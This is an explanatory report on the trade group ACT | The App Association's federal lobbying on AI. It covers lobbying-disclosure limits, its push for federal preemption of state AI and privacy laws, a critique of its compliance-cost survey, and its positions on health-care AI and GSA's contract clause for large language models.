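# ACT | The App Association's federal lobbying on AI policy

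## What is ACT, and how does it lobby the federal government on AI?

ACT | The App Association is a trade association in Washington, D.C., that lobbies for small and medium-sized technology companies. Independent software developers founded it in 1998, the year the federal government sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly. They worried that the case would disrupt Windows, the platform they wrote their programs for. ACT says its members now build mobile and web applications, manufacture connected devices or provide services to other businesses, in industries from agriculture to health care. AI is one of many issues it lobbies on, along with privacy, broadband, trade, taxes and merger rules.

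ACT's size is hard to determine. In a letter to the House Small Business Committee in the early 2000s, ACT claimed to represent over 3,000 "technology companies and professionals", a count that combines firms and individuals. Siviq's *Association for Competitive Technology*, an online summary of the group's 2024 tax return, places it among nonprofits in the $10 million to $25 million range. The return lists ACT as a 501(c)(6), a tax status for business leagues that lets them keep their donors' names private. More than half of ACT's money came from Apple, according to a 2022 Bloomberg report that The Verge summarized.

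ACT is separate from the App Coalition, the Application Developers Alliance and the Coalition for App Fairness, which have similar names. Epic Games and Spotify helped found the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against Apple's app store terms.

Morgan Reed is ACT's president. Taylor Downs and Graham Dufault are its policy contacts for congressional offices. In June 2022, Dufault gave a House subcommittee written testimony on privacy legislation as ACT's senior director for public policy. Another staff member, Brian Scarpelli, posted the comments on federal AI research that ACT sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy around the start of June 2025.

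In spring 2026, the group changed the name on its filings from "ACT | The App Association" back to the Association for Competitive Technology, which had already appeared in the letter from the early 2000s and on its 2024 tax return. ACT (2026) still used the App Association name in a March 13 letter to the House Science Committee, but the comments it filed with Australia's competition regulator on April 17 used the older one. The group is also registered in the federal lobbying database as the Association for Competitive Technology, so a search there needs that name.

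### Federal preemption

Much of the argument over AI in Washington concerns federal preemption, Congress's power under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause to override state laws with a federal law. For example, a state might require every employer that screens job applicants with AI to audit the software once a year. If Congress then required an audit every three years and forbade states to demand more, the state could no longer enforce its yearly deadline. If Congress instead set the three-year audit as a minimum, employers would still have to meet the state's stricter rule. Lawyers call the first kind of federal rule a ceiling and the second a floor. Even if a statute doesn't mention preemption, courts can find it when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Congress can also block state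 laws without setting a federal rule in their place. The 2025 moratorium would have done roughly that by barring states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years.

### What a lobbying report contains

Filings required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 are the main source of public information about who lobbies the federal government. An organization with its own lobbyists must register and then file a quarterly report, the LD-2. The report gives only one figure for the organization's lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists broad issue areas, the specific issues or bills within each, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each area, along with certain government jobs they used to hold.

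Lobbying disclosures can contain very little detail about AI. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Kirk Blalock, a lobbyist at an outside firm, signed on July 20, 2026 was for a client other than ACT. Under the code for the computer industry, it lists several app store and antitrust bills, then "Apple product features and functionality", then "Artificial intelligence", with no further detail on AI. It shows that seven lobbyists worked on this group of issues and contacted the Senate, the House and the Executive Office of the President. It does not identify the AI bill or policy involved, the senators they contacted or what they asked for.

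The spending is just as unclear, because the report gives a single total and nobody outside the organization can work out how much of it went to AI and how much to patents or taxes. The total itself is also unreliable. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, points out that some organizations include spending that does not belong in the report, such as the cost of lobbying state governments. This is partly because the form allows three accounting methods. Trade associations may use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state legislation and appeals to the general public, so two groups that do the same work in Washington can report quite different sums. Lobbying below certain quarterly thresholds does not have to be reported at all. ProPublica gives these as $3,000 for a hired firm and $13,000 for an organization with in-house lobbyists, and the government has since raised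 both for inflation.

The form also has no line for a group's position. ACT's reports for 2022 list "House and Senate Antitrust measures", followed by bill numbers, including that of the Open App Markets Act, a bill to loosen Apple's and Google's control over app distribution. The entry doesn't show whether ACT supported the bill, but ACT had opposed it in a January 2022 letter to Senators Durbin and Grassley, citing security and privacy.

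Most donors also go undisclosed. The Act requires a registrant to name an outside funder as an "affiliated organization" only if the funder gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. A company that pays very large dues but leaves the planning to the association's staff does not have to be named. The association also does not have to name a funder that its public website already lists as a member or contributor, provided the report gives the web address. This exemption does not apply if the funder runs the lobbying in whole or in major part. For a group with one dominant funder, then, disclosure depends mainly on whether the funder takes part in the planning, which is hard for outsiders to observe. ProPublica's summaries of ACT's reports omit the line for affiliated organizations, so they do not show whether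 ACT has ever named one.

### ACT's reports and its outside firm

ProPublica's compilation of ACT's in-house lobbying reports runs from the start of 2020 to the second quarter of 2023. The recurring subjects are privacy, standard-essential patents (patents that anyone following a technical standard such as Wi-Fi must use), broadband funding, digital health and antitrust. AI first appears in the report for the fourth quarter of 2022, in the phrase "FDA review of artificial intelligence (AI) driven medical devices", which recurs in the next two reports. Two quarters earlier, ACT had reported lobbying on the Food and Drug Administration's authority to approve software as a medical device, which is the same regulatory question under an older name. ACT's reported lobbying on AI therefore began as a health-care matter, and ACT listed both chambers of Congress, the Department of Health and Human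 Services and the FDA as the bodies it lobbied. It lobbied the Federal Trade Commission on privacy, and the Federal Communications Commission and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration on broadband.

By 2025 ACT's public statements on AI covered a much wider range of issues. ACT issued a statement on June 30, 2025 welcoming a change to the "AI pause", its term for the moratorium, and another the next day, when the Senate removed the provision from its budget bill. In the spring of 2026 it cautiously welcomed the CHATBOT Act, a bill on protections for children, and called pre-market review of AI "concerning". In another post, ACT argued that the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages, did not belong in a package of AI legislation. These statements include positions that the quarterly form omits, but they are not evidence that ACT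 met with anyone.

In 2023, *Bottom Line*, The Hill's column on lobbying, reported that ACT had also retained an outside firm, CGCN Group, to work on antitrust, in particular the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large platforms from favoring their own products. The firm's registration, reproduced on ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* page, covers antitrust measures and does not mention AI. The page shows no fees, but it lists twelve lobbyists on the account, nine of whom had worked in Congress or the executive branch, most of them for Republicans. One, John Stipicevic, had been a deputy chief of staff to Kevin McCarthy when McCarthy was House majority leader, and another, Tim Pataki, had served in the Trump White House until January 2021.

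ACT's campaign spending is small compared with its lobbying. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology Political Action Committee* page lists $13,000 in spending by the committee for the 2024 election cycle, up to the end of June. Political action committees report to the Federal Election Commission, and their contributions are separate from the lobbying expenses on an LD-2.

### One month of filings: March 2026

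Comments, letters and briefs are the most visible part of ACT's work, and March 2026 is a good month to observe it. AI lobbying as a whole was growing fast. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 percent of the total, had worked on AI in 2025, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* put the growth over three years at nearly 170 percent. The count includes anyone who reported AI even once, so it is a better measure of how widely the subject has spread than of how much effort goes into it. In mid-March the Trump administration unveiled a framework for AI policy, and lobbyists told Bloomberg Government that they would now turn from the White House to Congress (*K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going*, 2026).

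ACT made or joined 19 filings that month, by its own list. Nine went to foreign governments and international bodies and two to California. Of the eight that went to federal bodies, five concerned AI:

- On March 3, a letter to a Senate Commerce subcommittee that was holding a hearing on AI, in which ACT asked for a national framework.
- On March 9, comments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on the security of AI agents.
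- On March 13, a letter to the leaders of the House Science Committee in favor of faster permits for data centers and the energy infrastructure that powers them.
- On March 13 and March 17, amicus briefs (arguments from someone who is not a party to the case) in two courts, supporting the AI company Anthropic against the Department of War.

The comments to CAISI are typical of ACT's agency work. CAISI had asked the public how developers should secure AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. ACT recommended guidance that is clear, workable for small developers and protective of sensitive information. It also recommended that precautions depend on an agent's "operational authority". Under that approach, an agent that can only draft an email would presumably need lighter safeguards than one that can send payments. The principle is sensible, and it also suits small companies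 whose products do little on their own.

Little of this counts as lobbying under the Act, which centers on the "lobbying contact", a communication with a covered official in Congress or the executive branch about legislation, regulation or policy, with many exceptions. Judges are not covered officials, so the Anthropic briefs are not lobbying contacts. Neither is the brief described in ACT's *Always Be Filing* (2025), which supported Disney in a patent dispute with InterDigital. The Act also exempts comments that respond to an agency's published request and go to the official designated in the notice, and the CAISI filing seems clearly to qualify.

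The two letters to Congress are harder to classify. Testimony is exempt, and so is anything a group submits for the public record of a hearing. ACT's *Always Be Filing* (2026) describes a December 2, 2025 filing on children's online safety as a statement for the record of a House hearing, so that filing is clearly exempt. ACT's summary of the March 3 letter mentions the hearing but not the record. If the letter went only to the senators, it was a lobbying contact, and the same is true of the data center letter. The filing that most clearly counts as a lobbying contact is a March 13 letter, unrelated to AI, that urged the U.S. Trade Representative and the Secretary of Commerce to press South Korea over its planned regulation of online platforms.

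The Act narrows these exceptions by also counting work done in support of a contact. If ACT's staff research a point for a meeting with a Senate aide and later reuse it in agency comments, the research is a lobbying activity even though the comments are not. The Act also covers the meetings themselves, and ACT lists direct meetings with key staff in Congress and the executive branch among its regular methods, along with briefings, panels and receptions. Congress wrote the Act to expose these private conversations, but they leave less of a public record than the exempt filings do, because ACT posts summaries of its comments and briefs, while a quarterly report need only name "U.S. Senate".

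The list of lobbyists is also incomplete. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for the organization on lobbying over three months, so a lawyer who mostly writes comments and briefs may never appear. Members who come to Washington to make the case in person do not appear either, because ACT does not pay them to lobby, although staff time spent arranging their meetings can count toward the total.

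ACT brings such members to Washington every year. Its release *40+ Startup CEOs and Entrepreneurs Come to D.C. for Annual Advocacy Conference* (2026) announced that more than 40 founders and small-company leaders had arrived on May 3 to meet members of Congress and administration officials. According to the release, startups and small technology companies drive more than $1.8 trillion in annual output and support 1.6 million jobs. That is over $1.1 million per job, several times the average American worker's output, so the two figures can hardly describe the same set of small firms.

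## What does ACT want Congress to do about state AI laws and privacy?

ACT wants Congress to override state laws on AI and privacy and set a single federal standard for each. In May and June 2025, it supported a plan to block state AI regulation without replacing it with a federal rule. After that plan failed, ACT turned to asking for a federal AI standard.

### From a moratorium to a national standard

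House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium in their budget bill in May 2025. ACT welcomed it, arguing that most small-business AI carries little risk and that governments should enforce existing law instead of singling out AI. The Senate then revised the provision to focus more clearly on state laws about AI technology itself and to spare general laws that also cover conduct involving AI. ACT explained its support for the new version in *Update to AI Pause Provision Strengthens Focus on Supporting Innovation* (2025). It also saw the revised provision as a foundation for a federal framework.

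On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because talks on a compromise had just collapsed and even supporters gave up on the provision. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, said "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. ACT said it was disappointed and complained that state governments do not even agree on what "AI" means.

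In June 2025, ACT published a blog post calling for a moratorium to allow time for research and for consulting small businesses. In the October 30 version of the post, ACT (2025) asked instead for a federal framework that would preempt state laws on the same conduct.

In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard, and a draft executive order on state AI laws became public. ACT treated the draft mainly as a sign that Trump would sign a preemption law if Congress passed one. When the final order came in December, ACT objected that "a lengthy court fight" over its constitutionality would be no better than a patchwork of state laws. This was a reasonable worry, because while the courts decide, a small developer has to comply with a state law that may soon be unenforceable.

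ACT welcomed the White House's framework for AI legislation on March 20, 2026, but said most of the work still lay ahead. It wanted Congress to develop the framework together with a privacy law that also preempts state law.

The next proposal came from the House on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to the text quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). As of August 2026, ACT's *Publications* page listed no letter or paper on the draft, although the page leaves out press statements. On June 22, ACT (2026) commented on the House's work on children's safety, but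 the comment was about the App Store Accountability Act, not the AI draft.

The three-year clause would mainly have benefited the companies that train AI models, because it covered only laws on developing models. It would have done little for most of ACT's members, many of whom build products on other companies' models or use AI in their business. A state could still have regulated how a company uses AI to screen job applicants, for example.

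### Existing law

ACT (2026) made its case most fully in a March 3, 2026 letter to the leaders of a Senate Commerce subcommittee. It argued that existing law already forbids the harms that people fear from AI, and that a patchwork of new state laws costs small companies the most. It therefore asked Congress to set one national standard that overrides conflicting state requirements and that state attorneys general can enforce.

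ACT labeled the letter a statement for the record of the subcommittee's hearing, so it was not a lobbying contact. The letter gives 6.1 million as the number of American jobs behind ACT's $1.8 trillion figure, so the 1.6 million in the May 2026 conference release probably has its digits transposed.

The claim about existing law rests largely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and on similar state statutes. None of these laws has an exception for AI, so a company that falsely advertises its chatbot as safe for children is already breaking the law. ACT has also started a project to map the existing laws on civil rights, labor, safety and other subjects that apply to common uses of AI, so that legislators can tell whether a new law would fill a gap or duplicate an existing one.

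ACT is right that existing laws already apply to AI companies. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which opposed adding preemption to the 2025 defense bill, went too far in calling state laws consumers' "only recourse" against AI harms. But general laws mostly work after the fact, when a regulator shows that a particular practice was deceptive or harmful, while many state AI laws set requirements in advance. Utah, for example, requires certain companies to disclose that they use generative AI, a law Representative Doris Matsui (2025) cited in a letter against preemption. Under general consumer law, a regulator might have to argue case by case about whether concealing the use of AI misled anyone. Utah's law lets companies know what they must disclose before they launch a product.

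ACT's argument is also weak on privacy. In the same letter, ACT asks Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, which would hardly be necessary if existing law already dealt with the misuse of personal data.

### Fifty sets of rules

ACT's second claim is plausible in principle, because reading a new statute costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the expense is a greater burden on the small company. By March 2026, 44 states had at least one AI law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), and there was no comprehensive federal law.

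ACT's numbers are much less informative because they count proposals, most of which never become law. In May 2025 it said it was tracking more than 900 state AI bills, and in March 2026 it counted more than 1,400 state proposals. Reed called the latter "a tidal wave of conflicting regulations", though proposals have no legal force until they pass. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, tracked nearly 600 AI bills in 2025 and found that 73, about one in eight, had become law by late October. The Congressional Progressive Caucus gives around 100 measures in 38 states for the same year. The totals differ partly because people define AI bills differently.

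Even the count of enacted laws overstates the burden on any one company. A ban on election deepfakes, for example, does not affect a firm that makes bookkeeping software. A better measure would be how many enacted laws apply to one ordinary product, and whether its maker can obey all of them at once. ACT offers no such figure. In the March letter, it claims there is early evidence that even small differences between states can cause substantial costs, but it gives no source.

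ACT's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which set penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In its October post, ACT warned that small businesses could face "mountains of fees" if every state passed something similar. The post did not mention that Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk assessments, which S&P Global pointed out in an article that quoted the warning. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened against the law, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a court then blocked the law. By June 2026, Colorado legislators had advanced a narrower replacement. ACT can fairly say that this shows how hard it is for a state to write a workable AI law, but it can no longer use the original law as an example of what small companies must pay.

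ACT also cites an EU-funded study that estimated compliance at about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. ACT uses this figure to argue against inconsistent rules, but it is evidence about the cost of strict rules, which can also be uniform. The EU's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries. If Congress enacted Colorado's original law nationwide, the differences between states would disappear but the compliance cost would remain. ACT wants rules that are both uniform and light, and the study is relevant only to the case for light rules.

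### The cost survey

The same problem affects ACT's most detailed evidence, *The Hidden Cost of AI Regulations*, which it published in October 2025. ACT commissioned two online surveys from the polling firm TechnoMetrica. *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 516 American companies surveyed in late August, and *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 557 European companies surveyed over the following two weeks. TechnoMetrica recruited owners and senior managers through its panel partners, so the surveys were neither random samples of small tech firms nor polls of ACT's members. It accepted technology companies with up to 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue, and the median American company had 56 employees.

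TechnoMetrica asked companies how they use AI, what they spend and save, whether regulation slows them down and what worries them. The American results include no question about state laws. About 44 percent of American developers said regulation had delayed their products. When TechnoMetrica asked those 126 companies why, only 8 percent, or about ten, named fragmented rules. Approval processes, privacy requirements and uncertainty each came up more often.

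Other survey answers fit poorly with ACT's message. Among American companies, 54 percent expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, and 19 percent expected it to slow adoption. In Europe, 59 percent thought additional rules would strengthen innovation. ACT left these results out of both its executive summary and its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. In the release, ACT also claims that 76 percent of European respondents felt at least a moderate effect of regulation on adoption. TechnoMetrica's figure is 52 percent, and ACT reached 76 by including those who reported "only a slight effect".

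ACT's main cost estimate is that European and British companies lose an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year because AI tools and products arrive late. No respondent reported such a loss. ACT calculated it from two parts, explained in a footnote, and both contain an error.

To estimate lost revenue, ACT multiplied the median company's revenue ($2.15 million) by 29 percent, the share of companies with delays that had lost clients or business opportunities. It then multiplied the result by an assumed loss of 5 to 10 percent. ACT applied the 29 percent to all companies, although only 60 percent of the sample had experienced delays.

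For lost savings, it started with operating expenses of $1.75 million and multiplied them by four fractions:

- the 85 percent of companies that save money with AI
- the 60 percent that face delays
- the half of savings that ACT assumes depend on the delayed tools
- the 70 percent of losses that it assumes companies cannot work around

The result is about 18 percent of operating expenses, or $313,000 for a year's delay. But ACT never multiplied by the size of the savings, which was 8.9 percent of costs for the median company that saved money with AI. ACT in effect calculated as if AI saved these companies their entire operating budget.

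Correcting both errors, and keeping all of ACT's other assumptions, reduces the estimate by more than three-quarters:

| Average annual loss per European firm | ACT's figure | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $31,000–$62,000 | $19,000–$37,000 |
| Savings | $78,000–$313,000 | $7,000–$28,000 |
| Total | $109,000–$375,000 | $26,000–$65,000 |

The corrected figures are still rough. For example, they are based on assumed delays of three to twelve months, but most of the companies with delayed access called their delays minor.

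Neither version contains much about American state laws. ACT's example of a delayed product is Apple Intelligence, which Apple released late in Europe because of its concerns about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, also pointed to scholars who argue that clear, consistent rules can help small companies innovate. ACT is more careful in some places than in its headline. In its October post, it concedes that the full financial impact of state laws "remains unclear", and in its March letter, it cites the survey only for costs that are "unknown and potentially significant".

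### What would the federal standard require?

ACT is vague about the rule that would replace the states' laws. Its March letter recommends the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary industry standards, and duties that fall on whichever company can best reduce a risk. But an attorney general cannot sue a company for ignoring voluntary guidance. Congress would have to make some of that guidance binding, and ACT does not say which parts.

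ACT evidently wants the federal standard to be a ceiling, at least wherever state and federal requirements conflict, because it complains that the strictest state rules end up applying nationwide. However, it also calls the standard a "baseline", which sounds like a floor that states could build on.

Opponents of preemption focus on this point. Matsui argued that blocking state laws without a meaningful federal alternative would let the harms get worse. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 130 unions, consumer advocates and other groups asked congressional leaders to reject it, as Demand Progress announced in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption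 Bill* (2026).

ACT's proposal is better than the 2025 moratorium in that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standard if federal agencies neglected it. But they could not respond to a harm that the standard does not cover. A state legislature can pass a law on a new kind of chatbot within a session, while Congress has debated AI for years without passing a comprehensive law. Whether ACT's plan would protect consumers therefore depends on how much Congress includes in the standard and how often it updates it.

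### One privacy law

ACT has asked for a national privacy law for longer and in more detail. Reed set out the position in *Protecting Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. At the time, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and the main federal proposal was the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Reed wanted a federal law to override every state law "related to" it, without vague exceptions, so that a small company would not have to work out which law applied each time it did something new with data.

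Reed also opposed the rule, found in both APRA and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, that companies may process personal data only for purposes the law permits. He wanted processing to be legal unless the law prohibits it as likely to cause net concrete harm. Suppose an app maker collects crash reports to fix bugs and later wants to use them to train a model that predicts which customers will leave. APRA would require the company to find a permitted purpose that fits, while Reed's approach would let it go ahead unless the new use fell under a specific prohibition. Congress would write those prohibitions with the context and customers' reasonable expectations in mind.

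The argument for this is that AI often finds uses for data that nobody foresaw when collecting it. The objection is that customers cannot have agreed to such uses. Reed acknowledged that consumers cannot realistically understand and authorize every use of their data, and that privacy harms are hard to define. That difficulty counts against the proposal, which depends on lawmakers defining those harms in advance.

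Reed thought individuals did not need the right to sue, because government agencies can obtain redress in most cases. If Congress allowed private lawsuits anyway, Reed wanted companies to get a chance to fix the problem first, agencies to be able to veto baseless claims, and people who brought such claims to face penalties. Reed also wanted no fixed damages per person and violation, and did not want a violation in itself to count as an injury. These limits would stop lawyers from using technical violations to extract settlements from small firms, but would also stop many people with real grievances. For example, someone whose location an app sold without permission may have no financial loss to prove, and would then have little to sue for.

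In his testimony, Reed asked Congress not to exempt small businesses from APRA. The bill left them out of its definition of "covered entities," and it overrode state laws "covered by" the federal law. If the federal law did not apply to a small company, a court could conclude that it did not cover the state laws regulating that company either, and those laws would remain in force. A corporation with 5,000 employees would then follow one national standard, while a rival with 12 employees would have to follow the law of each state where it had customers.

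Reed presented this as a risk because the wording could be read either way. The risk is also smaller for the tiniest firms, because many state privacy laws have their own thresholds. Virginia's, for example, applies mainly to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year. But a popular app can pass that number with very few employees, so Reed's concern still applies to some of the companies ACT represents. Congress could fix the wording by overriding state laws for exempt companies too, but then no comprehensive privacy law would cover them. Reed proposed keeping these companies under the federal law, with duties that grow with the size and complexity of their data processing. Taking part in an approved compliance program would create a presumption that a company was obeying the law.

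Congress never passed APRA, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In March 2026 ACT was still asking for a federal privacy law in its letter to the Senate and its response to the White House.

### After the 2026 elections

Congress has not passed preemption of state AI laws either. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reporting, and concentrate on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a law could leave ACT's members with the problem Reed saw in APRA, in which the biggest companies would follow a national standard and everyone else would follow state rules. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress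 passes it first.

Democrats will then control Congress. Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation, but notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The administration cannot easily override state AI laws without Congress. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase those laws, and has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ACT's national standard therefore needs Democratic votes as well as Trump's signature, and Democrats are unlikely to give up state laws in exchange for the voluntary standards that ACT recommends.

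## What does ACT ask for on health-care AI and government purchasing?

Federal agencies can change the AI market without a new law. Medicare decides which medical tools it pays for, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which ones need its review before sale, and the General Services Administration (GSA) writes contract terms for companies that sell to the government. ACT approaches the health agencies mostly through a coalition it runs, the Connected Health Initiative (CHI), and comments on purchasing under its own name.

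### The Connected Health Initiative

CHI works on digital health policy and files its own comments. Its steering committee helps set its goals each year. CHI has previously listed the American Medical Association, Apple, Microsoft and Boston Children's Hospital as members, alongside small companies such as Podimetrics, which makes a mat that detects early signs of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The committee is much broader than ACT's usual constituency of small software firms. Its members can want the same policy for different reasons. For example, if Medicare pays for an AI tool, the developer gains customers and the doctor gets paid for using it.

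CHI's principles for AI in health care, published in 2019, call for oversight in proportion to risk, clinical validation of tools that help diagnose or treat patients, and payment policies that encourage doctors to adopt AI. Under the principles, whoever is best placed to reduce a risk should also have an incentive to do so. ACT repeated this idea in its March 2026 letter to the Senate.

A later CHI framework applies this idea to everyone involved in a health AI product, from the developer to the clinician. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. Under the framework, the developer should test the software and explain its limits, the hospital should check that the software works on its own patients, and the doctor should use it within those limits. If the developer tested it only on adults and said so, a hospital that used it on children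 would bear much of the responsibility for a missed case.

This division is sensible, but it is only guidance, and it helps least when several parties have each made a small mistake. It also suits developers, because a clear warning in the documentation shifts responsibility to the hospital. Many small hospitals have nobody on staff who could test the software.

### Medicare, the FDA and the health department

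CHI's payment requests are the easiest to trace to a decision. Palmer (2026) explained in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is good at pricing physical items, from a cotton swab to the wear on a CT scanner. But it has struggled for years to price an algorithm that predicts heart risk from a CT scan.

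In July 2025, CMS proposed its physician fees for 2026. It asked how Medicare could pay better for prevention and whether it should pay separately for digital therapeutics, which are software treatments that the FDA has cleared. In a statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Trump 2.0 backs digital health in proposed CY2026 physician fee schedule rule*, CHI said it had long urged Medicare to use the digital tools and wearables already on the market, and promised detailed comments. The statement was about digital health in general and did not mention AI.

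CMS's final rule that fall left the broad question for later. It did adopt billing codes that let Medicare pay for remote monitoring over as few as two days in a month, down from the previous minimum of 16. That helps companies that make wearables. But an American Medical Association panel that writes billing codes for the whole profession created them, so they are poor evidence of CHI's influence, even though the AMA has sat on CHI's committee.

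In July 2026, CMS proposed a new payment category, "Software as a Medical Service", for algorithms that support clinical decisions. This is closer to what CHI's 2019 principles asked for. But according to ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, the category excludes remote monitoring and prescription digital therapeutics, so it would not cover much of what CHI had praised a year earlier. CMS was responding to a problem that affects every seller of clinical software, and nothing in the proposal's outline suggests that CHI in particular influenced it.

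At the FDA, the main question is which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law generally exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if the clinician can review the reasons for its recommendation. Under CHI's principle that oversight should be proportional to risk, the FDA would apply light oversight to a program that reminds a doctor of a dosing guideline and strict review to one that looks for tumors in scans. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance so that it regulates less decision-support software. CHI favors this direction, but it was one of many groups seeking a change, and software companies had complained about the earlier guidance since 2022.

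Under CHI's principles, developers should describe a tool's intended use and risks in terms its users can understand. The principles leave open whether the government should require this. The health department has required makers of certified health-records software to disclose how their predictive tools were developed and tested, but in December 2025 it proposed to drop the requirement. Dropping it would save developers paperwork but make it harder for hospitals to carry out the checks expected of them under CHI's framework.

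### GSA's clause for language models

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It published a revised draft on June 17. ACT had also commented on federal AI procurement in 2024. Its main objection now is to the "Unbiased AI Principles," which came later, in a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office.

ACT (2026) filed its comments on August 3, when the clause was still a draft. ACT welcomed two of GSA's June changes, which exempted models that are incidental to a purchase or embedded in a "common commercial product" and confirmed that companies keep the rights to training data and models they develop independently of a government contract.

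ACT's most serious objection is to secret tests. The draft would let the government evaluate whether a model complies with the Unbiased AI Principles without disclosing its data or methods, unless it used the results to terminate the contract. If it did terminate the contract, the contractor would have to pay for removing the model. The draft also sets no minimum time for fixing a problem, so a small company could learn how the government had tested its product only when it was about to lose the contract.

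ACT accepts that publishing the exact tests would let companies build models just to pass them. It asks for a general description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed, plus a reasonable period to correct any failure. This is a good compromise, except that ACT wants the description to be "immutable". Models change quickly, and an agency with a multiyear contract would need a way to add tests for unforeseen problems.

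ACT's objection to the principles themselves is weaker. The draft bars contractors from "intentionally" embedding partisan or ideological judgments in a model, including through their choice of training data. ACT claims that virtually every model would violate this because every developer has to choose its data, but a developer that leaves out duplicate web pages to save computing power is not making a partisan judgment. ACT is more persuasive about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that determine how the models behave so that others can adapt them. A small company that adapts one for medical billing cannot find out why the original developer chose its data, so it may be unable to certify that the finished product complies.

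#### Flowdown and software updates

GSA's draft includes flowdown terms, which a contractor must pass on to its suppliers. These would apply many of the draft's duties to any "LLM Developer", which includes anyone who trains or publishes a model. ACT points out that this could cover a volunteer who posts an open-weight model online. Open-source licenses typically offer software "as is", so the contractor has no agreement with the volunteer that it could add GSA's terms to. The contractor would have to avoid the model or argue that the definition did not apply.

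ACT wants GSA to exempt open-source developers that do not host services. That would solve the contracting problem, but someone would still need to check the model, most obviously the contractor that chose it and is being paid by the government. The definition also covers parties that test models, which ACT warns could discourage outside security researchers from examining a model before release.

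The draft would also require contractors to notify the government of planned "material changes", defined as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. ACT argues that almost any change could meet that definition. A modern system may change hundreds or thousands of times a day, often automatically, and a contracting officer could not usefully review every change. ACT would limit the duty to changes "likely to affect" the contract, after weighing the importance of the system against the risk.

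ACT cites a mistyped command that caused an outage at Amazon and an edited error message that made a Cisco product fail. These examples show that the draft's definition is too broad to be practical, but they also show why the government doesn't want to rely on a contractor's opinion that a change is harmless. GSA could instead list the changes that always require notice, such as replacing the underlying model or moving government data to a new host.

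#### The popular chatbot

ACT's best example concerns the exemption for common commercial products. If enough people use ChatGPT, a contracting officer might decide that it qualifies and leave out the clause. A smaller company selling a specialized medical model to few customers would still have to pay for compliance while competing with the larger, exempt company.

GSA may not have intended this. The exemption is for a model "embedded in" a common product, such as a writing assistant inside a word processor, and an officer could decide that a chatbot bought as a standalone product does not qualify. ACT says only that the exemption might apply. It wants the clause to depend on how much government data the model will process and how sensitive the data is, which is better than the draft either way. The clause would then cover a chatbot that handles patient records, however popular it was, but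 might not cover a medical model that answers general questions.

ACT cites the cost of complying with other programs but does not estimate what this clause would cost. One example is a Defense Department estimate that a small company would spend more than $100,000 over three years to obtain a cybersecurity certification. That estimate shows how expensive compliance can be, but it is weak evidence of this clause's cost. ACT also asks GSA to build on existing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, much as it asks Congress to rely on existing law.

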